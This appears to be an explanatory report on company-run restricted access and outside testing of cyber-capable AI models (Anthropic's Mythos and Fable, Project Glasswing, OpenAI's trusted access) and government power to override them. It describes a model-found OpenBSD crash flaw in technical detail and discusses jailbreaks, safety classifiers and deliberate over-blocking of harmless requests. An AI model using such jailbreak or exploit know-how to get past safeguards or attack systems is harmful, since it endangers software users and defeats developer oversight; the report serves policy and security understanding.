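# Company-run access programs and private testing for dangerous AI models, and how government power overrides them

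## Restricted release, outside testing and state power: the basic terms

Some AI models have abilities that their developers judge too dangerous to offer to everyone, such as breaking into computers through previously unknown software flaws. Since 2026, companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, have had outside testers examine such models and then offered them first to selected organisations. No statute set up these arrangements, and the companies write the terms, choose the users and invite the testers.

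In June 2026 the US government overrode a company-run access program. Anthropic had just released one model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for partners the company had picked. Testers inside and outside the company, including two governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived three days after the release. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the model disappeared from Anthropic's site within hours of the letter. The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both versions for every customer. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of such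 models voluntary.

### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because the same model writes code, summarises contracts and answers chemistry questions, a restriction aimed at one dangerous skill tends to affect much ordinary work too.

Training such a model produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, which determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most users never have the file. They type requests into an app, or their own software sends them through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company operates, and users receive only the answer.

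The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) orders the ways of releasing a model from most to least restricted. At the most restricted end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The next levels are use through a single app, use through an API, and use through an API that also lets customers train the model further for their own purposes. At the least restricted end, the developer publishes the weights for download, sometimes with the training code and data. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. A company that runs its own model can read requests, refuse some, close an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model entirely. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, determined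 users can still find copies that others have stored or reposted.

Anthropic could obey the June letter in an evening because it had never published the weights. The same letter to the developer of an open-weight model would have done little more than stop new downloads from that developer. Theft would have much the same effect as publication, so the security of the weights matters to any restricted release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

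They also estimate that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year. If that is roughly right, restricting a closed model gives its chosen users a head start but cannot keep the capability scarce for long.

### Dangerous capabilities, and the case of the zero-day

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if misused. Most of the events of 2026 stem from one such capability, skill with zero-day vulnerabilities. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that its maker does not know about and has therefore had "zero days" to fix. An exploit is a method, usually code, for using a flaw in an attack, and a patch is a fix for the flaw.

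*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a strong reputation for security and often runs firewalls. The flaw was in how OpenBSD handles internet connections. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver confirms which stretches of data have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches it has sent that the receiver has not confirmed. When a confirmation arrived, the code checked that the end of the confirmed stretch was plausible but did not check the start.

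That omission is harmless by itself. The model then found a second fault. If one confirmation closes the only gap on the list and also opens a new one, the code tries to attach the new gap to an entry it has just deleted, and the machine crashes. This should never happen, because the start of the confirmed stretch would have to be both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. But the positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero, and the code compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works only when they are less than 2³¹ apart. If an attacker places the start about 2³¹ away, both comparisons come out wrong and the code treats both conditions as true. Anyone who can connect to the machine can therefore crash it.

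A thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen further findings. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. But until Anthropic reported it to them, the work was exactly what an attacker would have wanted done, because patching a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

A developer may not be able to teach a model to find software flaws without also teaching it to exploit them. The two skills seemed separable in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They had not trained it to write exploits. The skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop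 exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) worry most that the model could join several small exploits into a complete attack.

Whether such a model helps defenders or attackers more depends on timing. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and to some extent they did, but today they are a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way in the long run, after a dangerous transition period. The danger arises because flaws can be found faster than they are fixed. By their figures, in April 2026 maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Finding flaws had become easy, but checking them, repairing them and distributing the repairs still took people and time. The case for restricted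 release rests on this gap, and it holds only if the chosen defenders can fix enough flaws before a comparable model becomes widely available. Bengio and colleagues are less confident than Carlini's group about the outcome, and treat the balance between offence and defence as an open question.

The same difficulty arises in biology. In its launch post for the two versions, Anthropic reported that the model could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is both useful for gene therapy and worrying.

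### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to decline such requests. They also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful, and they check usage records for patterns of abuse. Each layer sometimes fails, so developers use several together, a strategy known as defence in depth.

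A stricter classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, and the developer chooses which error to prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. By Anthropic's count at launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though the share is presumably very large for people who work in security.

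The classifier evaluates the request, not the person making it, and no setting changes that. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to extort the hospital could both write "Find the vulnerabilities in this program." Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published shortly before Fable 5, called it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough for this. The two-version release works around the problem. Fable 5 blocks such requests from everyone, while Mythos 5 answers them and the developer relies on having vetted the users.

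A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, often an oddly framed request. Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A minor one extracts something that was probably harmless but that the safeguards blocked as a margin of safety. A narrow one unlocks a particular harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. A model can almost always be jailbroken in some way. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) summarised, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, and Anthropic conceded on the day it released Fable 5 that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. The fact that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore weak evidence of danger without knowing what the model produced and whether a weaker model would have produced the same. According to Anthropic,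 governments still had no agreed standard at the end of June 2026 for when a jailbreak should prompt them to act.

All of this requires the developer to run the model. Users of an open-weight model can train away its refusals and run it without the classifiers, and nobody can monitor what they do with it.

### Three decisions

Arguments about restricted models often run together three decisions that different people can make.

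In April 2026, Mythos Preview's own developer judged the model dangerous. Outside testers may inform such a judgement without making it. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short test before launch. Anthropic disclosed this and launched the model.

*Who gets access?* At first, the developer decided this too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a consortium with members such as Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. A consortium here is a group of organisations that a developer gives access to a restricted model for a shared purpose, on the developer's terms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in. An organisation approved for early or fuller access is usually called a "trusted partner",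 a term that doesn't specify who approved it. In spring 2026 the company did. From June the government was also involved, and a partner trusted by one may not be acceptable to the other.

In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have required Anthropic's caution, and that no government could have stopped a general release had the company chosen one. That was a fair description of US laws written for AI. About seven weeks later, the Commerce Department used an export law to do most of what the essay had said no government could. The essay's complaint still applies in a different form, because export law has no test for how dangerous a model must be before the government can use this power.

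### Contracts, voluntary agreements and legal orders

What an actor can force on another depends on the instrument it holds.

A contract binds those who sign it. A developer can attach almost any lawful condition to access. Anthropic, for example, requires business customers of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks. A customer who refuses gets no access. A partner given access can insist on what the contract promises, but it had no right to be offered a contract. Most private evaluators (testing bodies that belong to neither the developer nor a government) also work by agreement with the company whose model they test. They can decline the job or criticise the result as far as their terms allow, but they cannot hold up a release.

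A voluntary agreement between a company and a government looks more official but may be less binding. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, does the testing. Its parent institute, NIST, announced in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and this arrangement showed its limits in September 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to hand over Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, before launch. The refusal caused concern in Whitehall, but the institute could not compel Anthropic to provide the model.

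A legal order is binding even if the recipient disagrees with it. According to S&P Global, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in the June letter that access to the two versions by any foreign person would require a licence. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied the same evening.

| Actor | Works through | Can compel | Cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of the weights; contracts | Users to keep its terms or lose access | Rival developers; holders of published weights |
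| Partner | Contract | Whatever the contract promises | An invitation to join |
| Private evaluator | Agreement with the developer | Only what that agreement grants | Early access, or a delay in release |
| Government tester | Voluntary agreement | Nothing by itself | Early access, or a delay in release |
| Government with legal force | Statutes, licences, orders | Companies within its reach, as far as the statute goes | The return of weights already public |

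The last two rows can both apply to the same government in the same month. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Under one clause, the framework does not authorise any compulsory licensing of new models. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The government issued the June letter under one of those powers, so it could keep the framework voluntary and still require a licence for a particular model.

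The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the framework has gaps if major developers decline to take part, and suggested that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect companies' compliance. The suspension could well push companies towards taking part, because CAISI, though it can only ask for early access, belongs to the department whose secretary signed the letter.

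## 2019 to 2025: staged releases, company pledges and the first testing agreements

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. It could write coherent paragraphs. Laboratories usually published such models in full, but OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated spam and phishing.

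### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In May the company named this method "staged release". It intended the intervals to give people time to study each version before the next came out.

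It also shared the larger versions early with selected partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas studied how to detect its output. This was a small restricted release, although the partners used the model for research rather than to defend anything.

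OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so for a while. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. But the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI both followed OpenAI's example and held back large models of their own.

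Readers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Middlebury, another partner, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

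Nine months without apparent harm from GPT-2 are weak evidence that staged release prevents harm, because a model that was never very dangerous would have produced the same result. The release did set a precedent, in that the developer decided to delay the model, picked the early users and set the timetable, and nobody outside the company had a say in those decisions.

### From published weights to a service

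OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the GPT-2 release once people had downloaded the weights. For GPT-3, in June 2020, it kept the weights private and offered the model to approved customers through an API. Before a customer's product could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, how risky it was and who would use it. OpenAI could also cut off a customer's access later.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that sales would help pay for research. The others were that few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Because commercial interest and caution both favoured restricting access, it is hard to tell how much of the later secrecy was motivated by safety. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2,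 especially for powerful models from large companies. Attempts to withhold weights temporarily could also fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

The API did let OpenAI find and stop misuse, which it could not do with GPT-2 once the weights were public. According to OpenAI (2024), the company worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

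Developers still decided who got early access to their models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board", partly because outside auditors might soften their findings for fear of losing early access, but developers continued to make the decision themselves.

### What the White House asked for in 2023

By early 2023, AI companies were inviting outsiders to test models before release. The evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities and concluded that the versions it tested did not have them. OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one the team had tested. The team was later spun off as METR.

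That July, President Biden's White House turned outside testing into a public pledge. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) promised security testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts". The full text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is more specific about red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For every major launch of a model that the pledge covered, companies would organise red-teaming both inside and outside the company, with help from independent specialists in the relevant fields. Where relevant, they would pay significant attention to:

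- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyber capabilities, including the discovery of software flaws
- the model's use of tools and control of physical systems
- its capacity to copy itself
- bias and other harms to society.

They also promised to publish their testing procedures and, for significant new models, the results of safety evaluations, leaving out dangerous details where necessary.

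The pledge set no minimum number of experts, length of testing or level of access, and it did not require a company to delay releasing a model that did badly in testing. A company could have hired two specialists for a week, published a summary and released the model unchanged without breaking the pledge. PBS pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

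The July pledge covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so it did not apply to companies that trailed their rivals. The September text extended this to any model more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in those companies but still left out weaker models with one unusually dangerous skill.

The signatories had also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices. That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum published technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. It was less clear whether members would use it to share the results of dangerous-capability tests, partly because they feared leaks and antitrust law.

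### If the model can do X

A test is of limited use unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result. In September 2023, companies began publishing policies that tried to settle this, following an idea METR had introduced. Under these policies, often called if-then commitments, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place or the developer will delay the model.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives an example of a rule for models whose advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store its weights only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. People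 who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still accept the rule because it requires little of developers until the capability appears.

It is hard to know when a model has gained a dangerous capability. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had only books and search engines, but nobody can run it. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, at considerable expense, or simply give the model a biology exam. A low score is decent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it has crossed it. Some companies therefore add safeguards when a model gets close to the threshold.

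In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to adopt similar policies. The UK government stressed that they included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Under its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The frameworks would define which risks were intolerable. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quoted the strongest promise: in extreme cases, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the intolerable level.

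This was formally a promise to stop, but the company itself would set the limit, decide whether a model had crossed it and judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

### Coordinated pausing

One company's restraint also does little if a rival releases a similar model the next month. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed a five-step scheme to address this problem in September 2023.

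1. Evaluators test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers are told, and pause work on models like it.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
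5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

They described four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make anyone stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers help | Each developer |
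| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept, though they eventually wanted legal requirements. Their biggest worry was antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop selling something look very much like a cartel, whatever their motives. Having the auditor pass on news of a failed test, so that developers never negotiate with each other, might reduce this problem. They also worried about cheating, since a leading developer could trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and one that was behind might want a pause to catch up. Most importantly, they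 left open what counts as failing the test, which the rest of the scheme depends on.

In one variant of required pausing, regulators would use their existing powers instead of waiting for a new law. Alaga and Schuett were thinking of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, rather than the export law that the Commerce Department would use in June 2026.

### Coordinated disclosure

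In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed telling the right people about a dangerous capability early enough for them to prepare. They modeled this on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits for a patch before publishing.

A "finder", such as the developer or an outside tester, would report the capability to a "coordinator", preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report was and pass it to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. The defenders would check the finding and prepare countermeasures while few outsiders knew of the capability. Under the full proposal, Congress would create the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. Lead agencies would run working groups for each kind of risk, and developers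 would prepare response plans and look for capabilities that could help defenders.

The paper's worked example roughly resembles the events of 2026. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result, the company tightens its security, and officials then use the model to find flaws to patch. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

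Anthropic's Project Glasswing would later follow much of this plan, with the important difference that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. In its 2024 comment to the government, OpenAI had similarly suggested giving infrastructure operators early access so that they could strengthen their defences before a model spread.

O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, also found practical reasons why someone who found a danger in a model might not report it. No office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports, and companies worried that the government would leak their secrets. A tester who got a model to reveal classified nuclear information might face prosecution. By the end of 2025, Congress had not created a coordinator for such reports.

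### The first testing agreements, and CAISI

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, already required developers of the most powerful models to report certain safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues doubted that that section could support a permanent reporting system.

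Government testing depended on the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release to assess their risks, but no power to block a launch. Even willing companies found early testing hard to arrange. Earlier that year, as Anthropic tried to work out a procedure with the institute's UK counterpart, its co-founder Jack Clark said that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. By the end of 2024 the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

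President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The voluntary pledges and the two agreements survived because they did not depend on the order. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name, and directed it to focus on foreign models and national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its testing remained voluntary, and it signed agreements with more companies in 2026. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the US and UK bodies, though no rule required it. Hersey saw this partly as an attempt to avoid strict rules.

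### Pledges kept, bent and dropped

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the 2023 pledges against what the sixteen signatories had made public by the end of 2024, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. OpenAI met 83% of them, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming across all the listed risks or got credit for sharing information with the government, the latter because of the August agreements. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. These figures measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. The White House had set up no way to check, so outsiders could not distinguish such a company from one with no security.

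The if-then policies had their first serious trials in 2025. Anthropic's worked roughly as intended in May, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety level, with extra protection against universal jailbreaks and theft of the weights. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. It judged that the model had not reached the critical level, so it released the model and sped up work on safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, found it "chilling" that Google alone had defined the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it. According to Hersey, civil society groups also complained that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a new way.

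Under the policy in force in early 2024, OpenAI would not deploy a model rated "High" risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium". The later version quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement. It also drops persuasion, one of the four dangers OpenAI tracked in 2024. Strictly speaking, these changes broke no promise, because all twelve policies that METR compared provide for their own revision. A company can therefore abandon a commitment by following the procedure for updating its policy.

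In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's list of companies with published policies was missing six of the sixteen that signed in Seoul: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### Still untried at the end of 2025

By then, developers had delayed models, sold access through monitored services and let outsiders test models before launch. None had withheld its leading model from the public while letting a large consortium use it. Nobody knew whether a company would forgo public sales for long, whether rivals would also delay their releases, or how excluded organisations would react.

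No government had stopped the release of a frontier model because it was too dangerous. The US had come closest to a standing legal control with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule that May, days before companies would have had to comply.

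## February to early June 2026: how Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use restricted models

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided their newest models were worryingly good at breaking into software, and they restricted access in different ways. OpenAI sold its best models to everyone but made them refuse much security work until a customer proved their identity. Anthropic kept its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the market and chose about 50 organisations to use it.

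### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its predecessors. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, Anthropic withheld the model from most of its own staff for a 24-hour review to make sure it would not damage the company's internal systems. The company had never done this before. Staff began using an early version on February 24.

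Anthropic reported that by April the model had found thousands of serious zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

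Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models before long, and it wrote in May that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. It therefore gave selected defenders access first while it built better classifiers, which it planned to test on a less dangerous model. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it intended to sell later models of the same class.

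Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The policy is the company's version of the if-then commitments that developers began adopting in 2023. Under it, Anthropic assessed the dangers from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks, and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. Anthropic therefore made a new judgement when it withheld the model, and an outsider could not have used the policy to predict that decision or work out when the restriction would end.

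### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7. Its eleven launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four makers of chips, devices and network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom, Apple and Cisco), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could use it to scan their own code and open-source code.

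The partners could use the model only for defensive work. Anthropic expected this work to include searching their own code for flaws, testing compiled programs without seeing the source code, securing laptops and other devices, and carrying out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points.

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were also launch partners. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

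Anthropic's safeguards for Glasswing partners were looser than those for a public model. Its classifiers sorted suspicious use into three categories: work that almost never has an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; work that has some legitimate uses but could do great harm, such as developing exploits; and common, mostly harmless work, such as looking for flaws. On a public model with strong cyber skills, Anthropic planned to block everything in the first category and most of the second. For Glasswing partners, it monitored what the classifiers flagged but blocked none of it. It therefore relied on choosing the right organisations and noticing afterwards if one of them, or somebody using its account, misused the model.

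Partners at first had to keep much of what they learned confidential. Babu's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reported that the partners had asked for this, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. But many companies build their products from the same components, so the confidentiality clauses could keep thousands of firms outside the program from learning about flaws that threatened them too. In May Anthropic told partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* pointed out that findings no longer had to pass through Anthropic, which removed a possible bottleneck.

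### Ten thousand flaws and 75 patches

On May 22, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to catch a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

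The headline figure is hard to check because Anthropic gave only totals and a few examples for the partners, saying that more detail would put users of unpatched software at risk. It published much more about its own separate effort, which used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage in Anthropic's open-source scan, May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate of severity | 6,202 |
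| Examined by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real flaws, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the findings examined, 91% were real flaws, and the model had judged the severity correctly in 62%. If the rest resembled those examined, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. The 530 reports include 175 flaws that nobody had examined before they were reported, because some maintainers preferred to receive raw findings immediately.

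Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the proportion for flaws of every severity at about 6%, or 97 patches for 1,596 reports.

Anthropic explained that software makers conventionally have 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. It added that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of fixes was probably higher. Anthropic also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

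But most of the backlog in May was on Anthropic's side. More than 4,400 of the suspected serious flaws were still waiting for a person to examine them, and another 827 had passed that check but not yet reached a maintainer. More volunteers writing patches would not have cleared this backlog without more people to reproduce the flaws and write careful reports.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws. OpenAI had claimed in April that a similar tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Neither number is directly comparable with the 75, since Anthropic gave no severities for the 2,100 and OpenAI didn't define "contributed". But a weaker model used by people who own the code may do more good in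 the short run than a stronger one used to report flaws in other people's code.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but distrusted the data. He complained that almost nobody had patched anything and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not let them examine. The 90-day disclosure convention is a fair answer to the demand for immediate details, but it can't justify secrecy for long because it also sets a time for releasing them.

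### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI had started two months before Glasswing, with GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its own if-then policy. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions anyway. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers screened for suspicious requests and sent the riskiest to an older model, GPT-5.2.

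This was a nuisance for professional security testers. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI offered fewer refusals to individuals who verified their identity. Researchers and teams who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. Everyone still had to obey rules against stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

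On April 14, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers, and users in the highest ones could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs for malware or flaws without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor right for the company to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and hoped to automate the decisions over time. It did not name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's rollout to only about 40 organisations.

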